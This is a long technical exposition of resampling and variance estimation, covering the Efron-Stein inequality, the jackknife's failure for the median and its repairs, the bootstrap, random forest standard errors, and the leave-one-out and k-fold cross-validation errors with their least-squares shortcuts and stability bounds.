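Removing a draw instead of replacing it gives another bound. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), which studies counts of this kind, includes a version in which we compare f with any quantity that depends only on the other n − 1 observations. That quantity can be the leave-one-out value, Lᵢ:

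Var(f) ≤ Σ E[(f − Lᵢ)²].

This bound lacks the factor of ½, so it can be weaker. Removing a draw lowers the number of distinct values by 1 if its value appears only once in the sample, and otherwise has no effect. The variance is therefore at most the expected number of values that appear exactly once. For six rolls of a die, this is 2.41, which is worse than 1.35. After 60 rolls, almost every face has appeared several times, so the bound is about 0.001, whereas n/4 is 15.

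Steele applied the inequality to a harder problem, the length of the longest sequence of letters that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in two random words of n letters each. Replacing one letter changes this length by at most 1. With two equally likely letters, the new letter is the same as the old one half the time, which leaves the length unchanged. There are 2n letters in total, so the variance is at most ½ × 2n × ½ = n/2. This bound doesn't require knowing the distribution of the length or even its average. *A Central Limit Theorem for the Length of the Longest Common Subsequences* (2014) credits Steele with the first upper bound on this variance.

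These are bounds on variance, so on their own they give only weak limits on the probability of a large deviation. McDiarmid's inequality gives much stronger limits when replacing any one observation can change the result only slightly.

### How much independence is needed

The proofs rely on independent observations, but some dependent data can be written as functions of independent quantities. *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (2020) does this for random networks in which each node has a hidden random position that affects all its connections, making connections from the same node dependent. Leaving out one node at a time still gives a variance estimate that is, on average, at least the variance of the statistic on n − 1 nodes.

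Baslingker and Virág (2026), in *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs*, relax a different condition. They let each replacement depend on the observation it replaces, while keeping the n pairs of old and new values independent. Instead of the variance, their inequality uses the expected squared change when all the observations are replaced, and compares it to the sum of the expected squared changes when they are replaced one after another. When the replacements are independent draws, the first quantity is twice the variance, and the inequality reduces to Steele's bound.

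They prove that the inequality still holds if the old and new values in each pair are exchangeable. Having the same distribution isn't enough. Suppose the observations are uniformly random angles and each replacement adds the same small amount to the old angle. The new angles have the same distribution as the old ones, but the pairs aren't exchangeable, because the new angle is always slightly ahead.

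If the statistic is the sine of the sum of the angles, the n small changes all push the sum in the same direction. The total change is about n times a single change, so its square is about n² times the square of a single change, while the sum of the separate squares is n times that square. The inequality therefore fails by a factor that approaches n as the turn shrinks. If each angle were equally likely to turn forward or backward, the pairs would be exchangeable and the changes would tend to cancel. When each observation can take at most k values, Baslingker and Virág show that the inequality fails by a factor of at most k/2, however many observations there are.

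## Where deleting one point fails, and the variants that repair it

The jackknife variance formula fails for the median, which depends only on the one or two middle observations and so doesn't change smoothly with the data.

### The median

The running sample 2, 4, 6, 12 has a median of 5, halfway between 4 and 6. Removing either of the two lower observations leaves a median of 6, and removing either of the two upper ones leaves a median of 4. The four leave-one-out medians average 5 and each is 1 away from that average, so the squared deviations add up to 4 and the variance estimate is 3/4 × 4 = 3.

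The same thing happens for any even n. Let g be the gap between the two middle observations. Every leave-one-out median is one of those two observations, so it lies g/2 from the average, and

V = ((n − 1)/n) × n × (g/2)² = (n − 1)g²/4.

The other observations have no effect. Changing the 6 to a 5 halves the gap and lowers V from 3 to 0.75, while changing it to an 8 doubles the gap and raises V to 12.

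A larger sample makes the gap smaller but no more predictable in relative terms. For large n, the true variance of the median is about 1/(4nf²), where f is the density of the distribution at its median. *Jackknife variance estimator for the sample median* shows that n × g behaves like W/f, where W is a random quantity with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1. Putting this into the formula gives

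V ≈ W² × 1/(4nf²).

V is therefore the correct variance multiplied by a random factor, W², whose distribution stays the same however large n becomes. Efron stated this limit in 1979 and gave the factor's mean as 2 and its variance as 20. On average the estimate is twice the true variance, but in 63% of samples it is too low, because a few very large values pull up the average. When n is odd, V depends on two neighbouring gaps, and the same calculation gives a factor with mean 1.5 and variance 5.25. This is better, but the factor still doesn't converge to a constant as n grows.

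As a result, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true median only 70% of the time in a simulation of 10,000 samples of 50 observations, reported in the same notes on the median. Reaching 95% coverage required a multiplier of 15.33 instead of 1.96. The notes suggest averaging several gaps near the middle instead. With five gaps, the random factor has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.25.

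### What the jackknife requires

The jackknife works when a statistic is close to a constant plus a sum of separate contributions, one from each observation. The influence function gives the size of these contributions.

Write T(P) for the value of the statistic when we compute it from a whole distribution P instead of a sample. Now move a small fraction ε of the probability to a single point x, scaling down the rest to make room. The influence function is the rate at which T changes:

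I(x) = the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of [T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)] / ε,

where δₓ is the distribution with all its probability at x. Jaeckel credits the idea to Frank Hampel, who called it the influence curve. For the mean, I(x) is x minus the mean. For the variance, it is the squared deviation of x minus the variance. For the median, it is 1/(2f) when x is above the median and −1/(2f) when x is below, since only the side matters.

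The contribution of each observation is its influence divided by n:

T(sample) ≈ T(P) + (1/n) × Σ I(Xᵢ).

If this approximation is good, the variance of the statistic is the average of I² divided by n. For the median, I² is always 1/(4f²), which gives the correct variance.

The jackknife estimates each influence by (n − 1)(F − Lᵢ), where F is the full-sample estimate and Lᵢ the estimate without observation i. For the mean of the running sample, removing the 12 gives 3 × (6 − 4) = 6, which is exactly 12 minus the mean. For the median, the estimated influences are −3 for the two lower observations and 3 for the two upper ones. The pattern is right, but the size of 3 comes only from the gap between the two middle observations.

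The median resembles a sum of contributions, but not closely enough for the jackknife. Its variation is of order 1/√n, and the approximation error is smaller, of order n^(−3/4). But the effect of a single observation is only of order 1/n. With 10,000 observations, these orders are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the error is about ten times the effect the jackknife is meant to measure.

Jaeckel gives conditions that rule this out. The influence function must exist at the true distribution and at distributions near it, change little from one to another, and have a finite mean square. Under these conditions, both the ordinary jackknife and his infinitesimal version converge to the correct variance.

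### Deleting several observations at once

One repair is to remove more observations, so that the change in the statistic is large compared with the error. The delete-d jackknife computes the estimate without each possible set of d observations. If L_S is the estimate without the set S, then

V_d = ((n − d)/d) × the average of (L_S − their mean)².

When d = 1, this is the original formula. The factor (n − d)/d compensates for the overlap between the reduced samples. For the mean, the averages of n − d observations have variance d/(n − d) times s²/n, so the formula gives exactly s²/n for every d.

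Removing d observations typically moves the median by an amount of order √d/n, which exceeds the n^(−3/4) error when d is much larger than √n. Shao and Wu (1989) proved in *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* that the delete-d jackknife variance estimate for any quantile is consistent if √n/d shrinks to zero and the number of remaining observations, n − d, grows without limit. They also showed how fast d must grow for statistics of different smoothness. A fixed d is enough for sufficiently smooth ones.

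Deleting several observations at a time can require a very large number of refits, since there are 2,118,760 ways to remove 5 observations from 50. *Jackknife Methods*, a university course text, recommends using a random selection of perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 sets instead. It applies this to the median of 40 observations from an exponential distribution with mean 2. Deleting one observation at a time gives a standard error of 0.289, deleting six gives 0.316, and the bootstrap gives 0.328. The large-sample formula, using the true density, gives 0.316, the same as deleting six.

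That example makes the delete-1 jackknife look better than it is, because the gap between the two middle values happened to be close to its expected size. In half of all samples of even size, the delete-1 standard error is less than 70% of the correct value. Six deletions are also few for the theorem, which requires the number of deleted points to be large relative to √n, and √40 is about 6.

*The Efficiency and Consistency of Approximations to the Jackknife Variance Estimators* (1989) studies how to reduce the computation and proves that the mean squared error of the delete-d variance estimate shrinks faster than 1/n². The error of the delete-1 estimate doesn't always shrink that fast. For the median, Efron's limit implies that its mean squared error is about 21 times the square of the true variance. Since that variance is proportional to 1/n, the error shrinks only as fast as 1/n².

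### Lowering one weight slightly

Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife uses derivatives instead of deletions. Let Dᵢ be the rate at which the estimate changes with the weight on observation i, when all the weights start at 1/n. This is the influence function evaluated for the sample itself, and the variance estimate is

V = (1/n²) × Σ Dᵢ².

For the divide-by-n variance of the running sample, which is 14, Dᵢ is the squared deviation minus 14. The four values are 2, −10, −14 and 22, so the infinitesimal jackknife gives V = 784/16 = 49, compared with 116 from the ordinary jackknife. For this statistic, the ordinary estimate is always (n/(n − 1))³ times the infinitesimal one, a factor that falls from 2.37 with four observations to 1.03 with a hundred. With four normal observations and a true variance of 20, the infinitesimal jackknife averages 75, half the estimator's actual variance of 150. The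 upward bias that Efron and Stein proved for the ordinary jackknife therefore does not extend to the infinitesimal version.

Many estimates, including maximum likelihood estimates, are the solution θ̂ of an equation of the form Σ h(Xᵢ, θ̂) = 0. Adding weights to this equation and differentiating gives

Dᵢ = −h(Xᵢ, θ̂)/h′,

where h′ is the average derivative of h with respect to θ. For the mean, h is x − θ and h′ is −1, so Dᵢ is again the distance from the mean. One fit supplies everything in the formula, and under suitable conditions V converges to the correct variance. Influence approximations for large models use the same kind of calculation.

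The infinitesimal jackknife still fails for the median, however. With an odd number of observations, slightly lowering one weight leaves the same observation in the middle, so every Dᵢ is zero and so is V. With an even number, the median jumps. In the running sample, lowering the weight of the 2 by any amount moves the median from 5 to 6, so the derivative doesn't exist.

### Resampling with replacement

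The bootstrap does handle the median. If T₁, …, T_B are the results from B samples of size n drawn with replacement, the variance estimate is simply their variance:

V = (1/(B − 1)) × Σ (T_b − their mean)².

Four observations allow only 4⁴ = 256 possible draws, so we can calculate the bootstrap variance of the median exactly. For 2, 4, 6, 12 it is 5.98. Changing the 6 to a 5 lowers it only to 5.85, whereas the same change cut the jackknife estimate from 3 to 0.75. The bootstrap estimate changes less because the median of a draw can equal any of the observations. In a large sample, that median usually stays within about √n positions of the middle, so the variance estimate depends on many gaps between observations instead of one or two, and their irregularities average out.

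Efron showed that the bootstrap estimate for the median converges to the correct value. He also tested how well the bootstrap estimates the median's average absolute error, using 200 simulated normal samples of 13 observations each. On the scale he used, the true value was 0.95, and the bootstrap estimates averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.31.

The method requires B refits, however large n is. Efron reported that 100 repetitions of a discriminant analysis with 40 observations took 0.15 seconds on Stanford's computer and cost about 40 cents.

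He also explained how the jackknife relates to the bootstrap. A bootstrap sample amounts to a set of random weights, where the weight Pᵢ is the number of times observation i appears, divided by n. For a smooth statistic, we can approximate the bootstrap result by a straight-line expansion around equal weights:

T_b ≈ F + Σ (Pᵢ − 1/n) × Dᵢ.

Each weight has variance (n − 1)/n³, and each pair of weights has covariance −1/n³. Since the Dᵢ sum to zero, the variance of the weighted sum simplifies to (1/n²) × Σ Dᵢ², which is the infinitesimal jackknife. The ordinary jackknife replaces the derivatives Dᵢ with finite differences.

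The linear expansion is exact for the mean, so the bootstrap and the infinitesimal jackknife both give 3.5 for the running sample. The divide-by-n variance isn't linear in the weights, and the bootstrap gives 45.9 where the infinitesimal jackknife gives 49. The median jumps as the weights vary, so a linear approximation fits it poorly, but the bootstrap doesn't need one.

### Standard errors for random forests

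A random forest predicts by averaging many decision trees. Each tree is fitted to a different bootstrap sample and considers only a random selection of the input variables at each split. Without the random selection of variables, the method is called bagging, which is a way to gain stability. We could estimate how much the forest's prediction for a given input would change with a new training set by bootstrapping the whole forest, but this would mean growing hundreds of forests.

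Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, avoid refitting the forest for each deleted observation by reusing the trees already grown. About 37% of the bootstrap samples omit any given observation. Averaging the predictions of the trees grown on those samples approximates the prediction of a forest grown without that observation. The usual jackknife formula then estimates the variance of the forest's prediction.

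The infinitesimal jackknife also needs no new trees. Let Nᵢ be the number of times observation i appears in a tree's bootstrap sample, and let t be that tree's prediction. The variance estimate is

V = Σ Cov(Nᵢ, t)²,

where the covariance is across trees. A single tree can change abruptly when the data change, but the average over all possible bootstrap samples varies smoothly with the observations' weights. The derivative for observation i is n × Cov(Nᵢ, t), which leads directly to this formula. The median shows the effect of the averaging. The average of all 256 bootstrap medians of the running sample is 5.625, and the infinitesimal jackknife gives this average a variance of 5.10, although it gives no answer for the median itself.

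With only B trees, each covariance contains random error, which makes its square too large on average. Over n observations, this adds roughly n/B times the variance of the individual trees' predictions. If there are as many trees as observations, the excess is about as large as the variance of a single tree's prediction. Wager and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess, which reduces the number of trees needed from on the order of n^1.5 to on the order of n. The ordinary jackknife has a similar problem and needs about 1.7 times as many trees as the infinitesimal jackknife for the same accuracy.

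They tried the method on spam detection, training forests on 3,065 e-mails with 57 features. Forests that considered 5, 19 or all 57 features at each split had similar accuracies of 95.1%, 95.2% and 94.7%, but their standard errors differed. With all 57 features at each split, the standard errors were large, which suggests that more data would help. With 5, they were mostly below 0.1, even for messages with a predicted spam probability near one half, so more data would probably not resolve those cases.

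These standard errors measure how much the prediction would vary, not how wrong it is. In another example, a forest predicted the fuel consumption of a 1982 Dodge Rampage almost exactly, but the standard error was 2 miles per gallon. The vehicle is part car and part truck, and Wager and colleagues suggest that the forest could not consistently group it with either.

According to *Empirical Likelihood for Random Forests and Ensembles* (2025), Wager and Athey proved in 2018 that the infinitesimal jackknife gives consistent variance estimates for "honest" forests, which use separate observations to choose a tree's splits and to make its predictions. In *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Peng, Mentch and Stefanski, 2021), the main requirement is again that the averaged statistic be close to a sum of individual contributions. The method works for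 bagged means and variances, but averaging over bootstrap samples makes a statistic smooth without necessarily making it close to linear. For the bagged maximum of uniformly distributed data, the method gives on average only about a quarter of the true variance, even in large samples.

Large subsamples cause a related problem. Many forests fit each tree to k of the n observations, drawn without replacement. Two such subsamples share k²/n observations on average, which with n = 100 is 1 for k = 10 but 25 for k = 50. Xu, Zhu and Shao (2022), in *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics*, argue that estimates based only on the effects of single observations can then be badly biased. They use a different identity for a forest that averages over all subsamples:

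variance of the forest = variance of one tree across data sets − average variance among trees from the same data set.

Trees fitted to subsamples that share no observations give an unbiased estimate of the first quantity, and the spread of all the trees gives the second. The method requires k to be at most n/2. The difference between the two estimates can be negative, so they also smooth the estimates. Their proof of consistency covers only k that grows more slowly than √n, although the method is meant for larger k.

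Juergens (2025), in *Jackknife Variance Estimation for Hájek-Dominated Generalized U-Statistics*, proves that the plain jackknife is consistent for averages over subsamples if the contributions of single observations account for nearly all the variance and the squares of those contributions obey a law of large numbers. This condition holds for a nearest-neighbour method whenever the subsample size grows more slowly than the sample size n. It is harder to establish for forests, and Xu and colleagues note that it is difficult to assess in practice.

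Even a good variance estimate doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval. RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, point out that the main theorems on forest intervals assume infinitely many trees, while the results for finite forests concern only the error in the variance estimate. They propose growing a few more forests on bootstrap samples and using the root mean square difference between these forests' predictions and the original prediction as the standard error. The interval uses Student's t distribution, with one degree of freedom per extra forest. One extra forest is enough in principle, but the 95% multiplier on the standard error is then 12.7, compared with 2.57 for five.

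Their guarantee needs only slightly more than n/k trees per forest, but its conditions are demanding. Replacing one of a tree's k observations must change the tree's prediction by at most a constant divided by k. A fully grown tree can violate this, because its prediction may depend on a single observation. The subsample size k must also grow more slowly than the fourth root of n, which is only 10 when n is 10,000. Forests commonly train each tree on a fixed fraction of the data instead.

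## The leave-one-out error of a learning algorithm

Measuring how wrong a learning algorithm's predictions are, which standard errors don't show, requires examples that the algorithm did not train on. Leaving one example out of the training set provides such an example.

### From a statistic to a predictor

Remove example i, train the algorithm on the other n − 1 examples, and compute the resulting model's loss on example i. The leave-one-out error is the average of these losses over all n examples:

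leave-one-out error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(S⁻ⁱ, zᵢ),

where zᵢ is example i, S⁻ⁱ is the sample without it, and ℓ is again the loss of the model trained on the first argument and tested on the second.

For the running sample 2, 4, 6, 12, with the mean as the predictor and squared-error loss, this gives:

| Example left out | Prediction from the other three | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.33 | −5.33 | 28.44 |
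| 4 | 6.67 | −2.67 | 7.11 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 64 |

The last column averages 24.89, compared with a training error of 14. The errors are larger because the left-out observation no longer pulls the prediction towards itself. With the true mean of 7 and variance of 20 assumed earlier, the risk is 21, so the leave-one-out error is 3.89 too high and the training error is 7 too low.

The jackknife uses the same four leave-one-out means, but it compares them with each other and with the full estimate, not with the observations left out. When 12 is left out, the jackknife uses the difference between the resulting mean, 4, and the average of the four means, 6, whereas the leave-one-out error uses the difference between 4 and 12. The jackknife's result, 4.67, estimates the variance of the sample mean, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The leave-one-out error, 24.89, estimates the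 error in predicting a new observation, which can't fall below 20 on average however much data we collect.

Leaving examples out also fixes the problem that the nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error, because the rule now labels each point using the nearest other point.

### Why it is almost unbiased

The expected leave-one-out error on n examples equals the expected risk of the same algorithm trained on n − 1. To prove this, take any one term of the average. The model comes from n − 1 independent draws, and zᵢ is another independent draw from the same distribution. To that model, zᵢ is a new example, so the expected loss on it is the model's risk. Averaging over the training examples as well gives

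E[ℓ(S⁻ⁱ, zᵢ)] = E[risk after training on n − 1 examples].

The right-hand side is the same for every i, so it is also the expectation of the average. The n losses don't have to be independent, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Kearns and Ron state the result for symmetric algorithms, but it holds without symmetry when the draws are independent, because any n − 1 of them, kept in order, have the same joint distribution.

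The mean predictor confirms this. Its leave-one-out error is n/(n − 1) times the unbiased variance estimate, here 4/3 × 18.67 = 24.89. If the true variance is 20, the leave-one-out error averages 26.67, which is the expected risk after training on three observations. The expected risk after training on all four is 25, so the leave-one-out error is 1.67 too high on average, while the training error is 10 too low. With a hundred observations, the leave-one-out error is only 0.002 too high on average.

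This small discrepancy is why textbooks call the leave-one-out error "almost unbiased". *Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* explains that the "almost" refers to the one missing training example. Bousquet and Elisseeff express the bias as the average change in the loss on a new example when one training example is removed. The leave-one-out error therefore has almost no bias for an algorithm whose predictions barely change when an example is removed, even if those predictions are poor.

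The bias is usually upward, because training on less data usually means a higher risk. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) notes that this isn't guaranteed for the nearest-neighbour rule. For example, suppose a tenth of all examples have input 0 and the label "yes", and the rest have inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the label "no". After training on one example, the rule gives every point the same label and is wrong 18% of the time on average. After training on two, it is wrong 19.1% of the time, because if their labels differ, more than half the interval is usually closer to the "yes" example. The leave-one-out error for a sample of two therefore averages 18%, which is lower than the 19.1% risk of the rule trained on both examples.

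### What the average leaves open

*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) traces the first theoretical analysis of this argument to Luntz and Brailovsky and dates their work to 1967, though other authors cite a 1969 paper. Luntz and Brailovsky already knew that an estimate that is good on average can be poor for a single sample. They gave an example in which the leave-one-out error is small but the risk varies widely, and they connected this variation to the algorithm's sensitivity to small changes in the data. In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked whether a small leave-one-out error makes a small risk highly probable for most classification algorithms of practical interest.

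Statisticians were developing the method at about the same time. According to Arlot and Celisse, Hills in 1966 and Lachenbruch and Mickey in 1968 used early versions to estimate the error rates of classification rules. Stone, Allen and Geisser independently introduced the general method in the mid-1970s.

The leave-one-out error from a single sample can be very misleading. Suppose the four observations had been 6, 7, 7, 8, from the same distribution with mean 7 and variance 20. The leave-one-out error would be 0.89, but the rule "predict 7" has a risk of 20. The theorem allows this because it concerns the average over samples, where high errors from unusually spread-out samples offset low ones like this.

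Kearns and Ron warn that the n leave-one-out tests are not independent, so their average may vary more than that of n independent trials. In the running sample, the 12 is the test example once and a training example three times, so one unusual value affects all four tests. How much the leave-one-out error varies depends on the algorithm.

The theorem also requires repeating every step that uses the data each time an example is left out. Suppose we try twenty versions of an algorithm and keep the one with the smallest leave-one-out error. That error tends to be too low, because it is partly due to luck on this sample. Arlot and Celisse describe the remedy, which Stone called "double cross". It treats the choice among the twenty as part of the algorithm and repeats that choice each time an example is left out.

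### A shortcut for least squares

The definition requires n fits, but least squares needs only one. Least squares predicts a label by a weighted sum of the inputs and chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. Each fitted value is then a weighted sum of the observed labels,

ŷᵢ = hᵢ₁y₁ + hᵢ₂y₂ + … + hᵢₙyₙ,

where the coefficients depend only on the inputs. The coefficient on the example's own label, hᵢᵢ, is its leverage, written hᵢ from here on. Raising yᵢ by 1 raises its own fitted value by hᵢ.

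*Ridge Regularization* (2020) gives a derivation of the shortcut due to Golub and colleagues in 1979. Let y* be the prediction for example i from the model trained without it. If we add example i back with the label y* instead of yᵢ, the same model is still the best fit, because it has the smallest possible sum of squared errors on the other examples and fits the relabeled example perfectly. The fitted value for example i is therefore y*.

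Compared with the original sample, only one label has changed, from yᵢ to y*. This moves the fitted value from ŷᵢ by hᵢ times the change in the label:

y* = ŷᵢ + hᵢ(y* − yᵢ).

Subtracting both sides from yᵢ and collecting the terms in yᵢ − y* gives

yᵢ − y* = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ).

In least squares, the leave-one-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by 1 minus the leverage. Predicting by the mean is least squares with a single constant input, and the leverage of each of the four labels is its weight in the mean, 1/4. Dividing the ordinary residuals −4, −2, 0 and 6 by 3/4 gives −5.33, −2.67, 0 and 8, as in the table. The mean square of the ordinary residuals is 14, so the leave-one-out error is 14 × (4/3)² = 24.89, without any refitting.

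When the leverages differ, the correction can be much larger. Suppose the labels 2, 4, 6, 12 have inputs 1, 2, 3, 10 and we fit a straight line. The leverages are 0.43, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.97. The last is high because that point is far from the others, so the line has to pass close to it. Its ordinary residual is only −0.24, but dividing by 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 gives a leave-one-out residual of −8. Leaving the point out confirms this, since the other three lie exactly on a line that predicts 20 at input 10, where the label is 12. The training error is 0.48 and the leave-one-out error is 17.1, nearly all of it from that one point.

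Some programs centre the inputs before calculating leverage. As *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) explains, we must then subtract a further 1/n from the denominator to account for the fitted constant. For the last point above, the centred leverage is 0.72 and 1/n is 0.25.

If the leverage is 1, the ordinary residual is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. This happens, for instance, when only one example has a nonzero value for some input, so the other examples contain no information about that input's weight.

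Fox and Monette (2026), in *Computational and technical notes on cross-validating regression models*, timed the shortcut on a regression of fuel economy on horsepower for 392 cars. It took 1.7 milliseconds on average, compared with 207 for refitting, and both methods gave a leave-one-out error of 19.25. The training error was only slightly lower, at 18.99, because the regression had just three coefficients to estimate from 392 cars.

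### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the sum of squared errors. The same derivation works. Putting the example back with its predicted label adds no error and leaves the penalty unchanged, and the fitted values are still weighted sums of the labels. Only the leverage changes, to

hᵢ(λ) = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ,

where X is the table of inputs, with one row per example, xᵢ is row i written as a column, and I is the identity matrix. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves the result another way, by working out how the inverse matrix changes when one row is removed, and confirms that it is exact for any set of inputs.

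Suppose we penalise the constant prediction for the running sample with λ = 1. The prediction becomes 24/5 = 4.8, and each leverage falls from 1/4 to 1/5. The training error rises from 14 to 15.44, but the leave-one-out error falls from 24.89 to 24.13. Choosing λ by training error alone would always lead to no penalty, whereas leave-one-out error can show when some shrinkage helps. A single matrix decomposition gives the leverages for every λ.

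The shortcut is exact only if the penalty keeps the same weight relative to each remaining squared error when an example is removed. It is not exact for an algorithm that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, because averaging over fewer examples gives each remaining error slightly more weight.

With more inputs than examples, least squares can usually fit every label perfectly, so all the residuals are zero and all the leverages are 1. *Ridge Regularization* shows that the shortcut still has a useful limit as λ shrinks to zero. Let K be the n × n matrix of inner products between the examples' inputs. For ridge regression, the leave-one-out residual equals

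[(K + λI)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

If K has an inverse, we can set λ to zero. This gives the leave-one-out error of the model that fits the training data exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights. The training error of this model is zero and therefore uninformative. If the model also includes a constant term that isn't penalized, we need a different version of the formula.

### Models without an exact shortcut

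The derivation requires the fitted values to be weighted sums of the labels with fixed coefficients. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes/no label, doesn't meet this requirement. Its standard fitting method solves a series of weighted least-squares problems, and Fox and Monette apply the shortcut to the last one. The result is approximate because refitting would change the weights. On data about whether 753 women were in the labour force, the approximate and exact methods both gave an error rate of 32.0%, but the approximate method took about 2 milliseconds and the exact method about 1.3 seconds.

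The lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights, which makes some exactly zero. Removing an example can change which weights are zero, so a single formula based on the full fit isn't enough to give the exact leave-one-out error. Burn (2025), in *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso*, computes it by following these changes for every leave-one-out sample as the penalty varies. The computation took 0.004 seconds for 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. For simulated data with 1,600 examples and 1,600 inputs, it took up to 236 seconds on average, whereas an approximate version that doesn't follow the changes took 0.16 seconds.

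Decision trees and neural networks generally have no exact shortcut either, so calculating the error exactly means training n models. For many models fitted by minimising a smooth loss, one step of Newton's method from the full fit gives an approximation. *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II* (2026) extends this approximation to some penalties that aren't smooth.

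### k-fold cross-validation

In 1975 Geisser proposed k-fold cross-validation, an alternative that takes less computation. We divide the sample at random into k folds of about equal size, train on all the folds except one, and test on that one. We repeat this until each fold has been the test set once, then average the loss over the folds. Leave-one-out is the special case k = n.

With 10,000 examples, ten-fold cross-validation trains 10 models, while leave-one-out normally trains 10,000. For least squares and ridge regression, however, leave-one-out takes less computation than ten-fold cross-validation, because a shortcut gives the leave-one-out error from a single fit.

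The saving in computation comes with more bias, since each model trains on only n(1 − 1/k) examples. For the mean predictor, the expected excess over the risk at size n is

σ²/(n(k − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the data. Burn cites a theorem by Burman with the same form: for a fixed number of inputs and large n, the bias is approximately c/(n(k − 1)), where c depends on the problem. Going from two folds to ten cuts it by a factor of nine. For leave-one-out, it is of order 1/n².

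The result also depends on how the sample is divided. The three ways to split the running sample into two pairs give errors of 41, 26 and 17. Leave-one-out has only one possible division, so it always gives 24.89.

Burman also proposed a correction for the bias, which Arlot and Celisse describe. We test each of the k models on the whole sample, average their errors, and subtract the training error of the full model. The difference estimates how much training on less data increases the error, and we subtract it from the cross-validation error. For leave-one-out on the running sample, the four models have an average error of 15.56 on the whole sample, so the correction is 15.56 − 14 = 1.56 and the corrected estimate is 23.33. For the mean predictor, this correction removes the bias completely.

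Ten-fold cross-validation is often enough in practice. Arlot and Celisse report experiments by Molinaro and colleagues, on simulated and biological data, in which leave-one-out generally had the smallest bias but ten-fold cross-validation came close throughout. In regression experiments from 1992, Breiman and Spector found that leave-one-out estimated the risk best, but ten-fold cross-validation selected better models.

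## How accurate the leave-one-out error is

Consider a rule that ignores the inputs and always predicts whichever label is more common in its training sample. If the labels are fair coin flips, its risk is 50% whatever it predicts. If a sample of 100 labels splits 50/50, removing any example leaves 49 with the same label and 50 with the other, so the rule predicts the other label and gets the removed example wrong. The leave-one-out error is therefore 100%.

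In 100 coin flips, a 50/50 split has probability 0.08, and the leave-one-out error is then off by 0.5. This adds 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 to the mean squared error. All the other samples add only 0.0025, which is also the mean squared error of a test on 100 fresh examples. The total is 0.0224, so leave-one-out on 100 flips is about as accurate as a test on 11 fresh examples.

The leave-one-out error is still unbiased here. When the labels aren't tied, it equals the training error, which is too low by about 4 percentage points on average, and this offsets the rare overestimate when they are tied. The training error doesn't overestimate in a tie, and its mean squared error is only a ninth as large. Ties become rarer as the sample grows, but slowly, because their probability is about 0.8/√n. With 10,000 flips, the leave-one-out error is only as accurate as an estimate from about 124 fresh examples.

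By contrast, when the prediction is the mean of 100 normal observations and the loss is squared error, leave-one-out has a mean squared error only 2% higher than that of a test on 100 fresh observations. Removing one observation moves the mean slightly, but it can reverse the majority rule's prediction everywhere.

### When one example barely changes the predictions

Rogers, Devroye and Wagner based their bounds of the 1970s on this kind of insensitivity, now known as hypothesis stability. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, gives a short modern proof. Suppose that the loss is never more than B, and that removing one training example changes the loss on a new example by at most ε on average. Write C for the leave-one-out error and R for the risk of the model fitted to all n examples. Then

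E[(C − R)²] ≤ B²/n + 6Bε.

The proof expands the square into R² − 2RC + C². The expectation of R² is the expected product of the full model's losses on two new examples. RC and C² are also averages of products of two losses, each from a model tested on an example outside its training set. In n of the terms of C², a loss is multiplied by itself, and these terms add at most B²/n. In the other products, the models are trained on nearly the same data, so replacing an example with a new one changes little. The expectations of R², RC and C² are therefore all close to the same number p, and p − 2p + p = 0. The remaining differences add up to at most 6Bε.

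For a rule that uses the k nearest neighbours, removing an example can change the prediction only if the example is one of those neighbours, which happens with probability k/n. With a loss of 0 or 1, the bound is (6k + 1)/n, the same form as Rogers and Wagner's result. For the majority rule with 100 flips, ε is 0.04 and the bound is 0.25, about eleven times the true value of 0.0224. Both values shrink like 1/√n, so in this case the bound is too large by a roughly constant factor.

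Kearns and Ron state the result as a high-probability bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leave-one-out error differs from the risk by at most

√((1/(2n) + 3(β₁ + β₂))/δ).

Here β₁ is the probability that removing an example changes the predictions on a fraction β₂ or more of new inputs. Suppose n = 10,000, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.0001. The bound is then 0.084 for δ = 0.05 and 0.59 for δ = 0.001. With 10,000 fresh test examples, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives 0.014 and 0.019, respectively.

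The dependence on δ is poor because the proof controls only the average squared error. If that average is v, the squared error can reach v/δ in a fraction δ of samples. Kearns and Ron use the majority rule to show that this is sometimes unavoidable. With 10,000 coin flips, an even split has probability 0.008, so any valid bound for δ = 0.007 must be at least 0.5. Better dependence on δ requires limiting the largest possible change in the loss, as uniform stability does, rather than the average change.

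### When only the risk is stable

Many algorithms may lack hypothesis stability. Suppose the best rule in a class has an error of 20%, and another rule, which makes its mistakes on different inputs, has an error of 20.1%. A single example can make an algorithm that minimises training error switch between them. The two rules disagree on about 40% of inputs, but their errors differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

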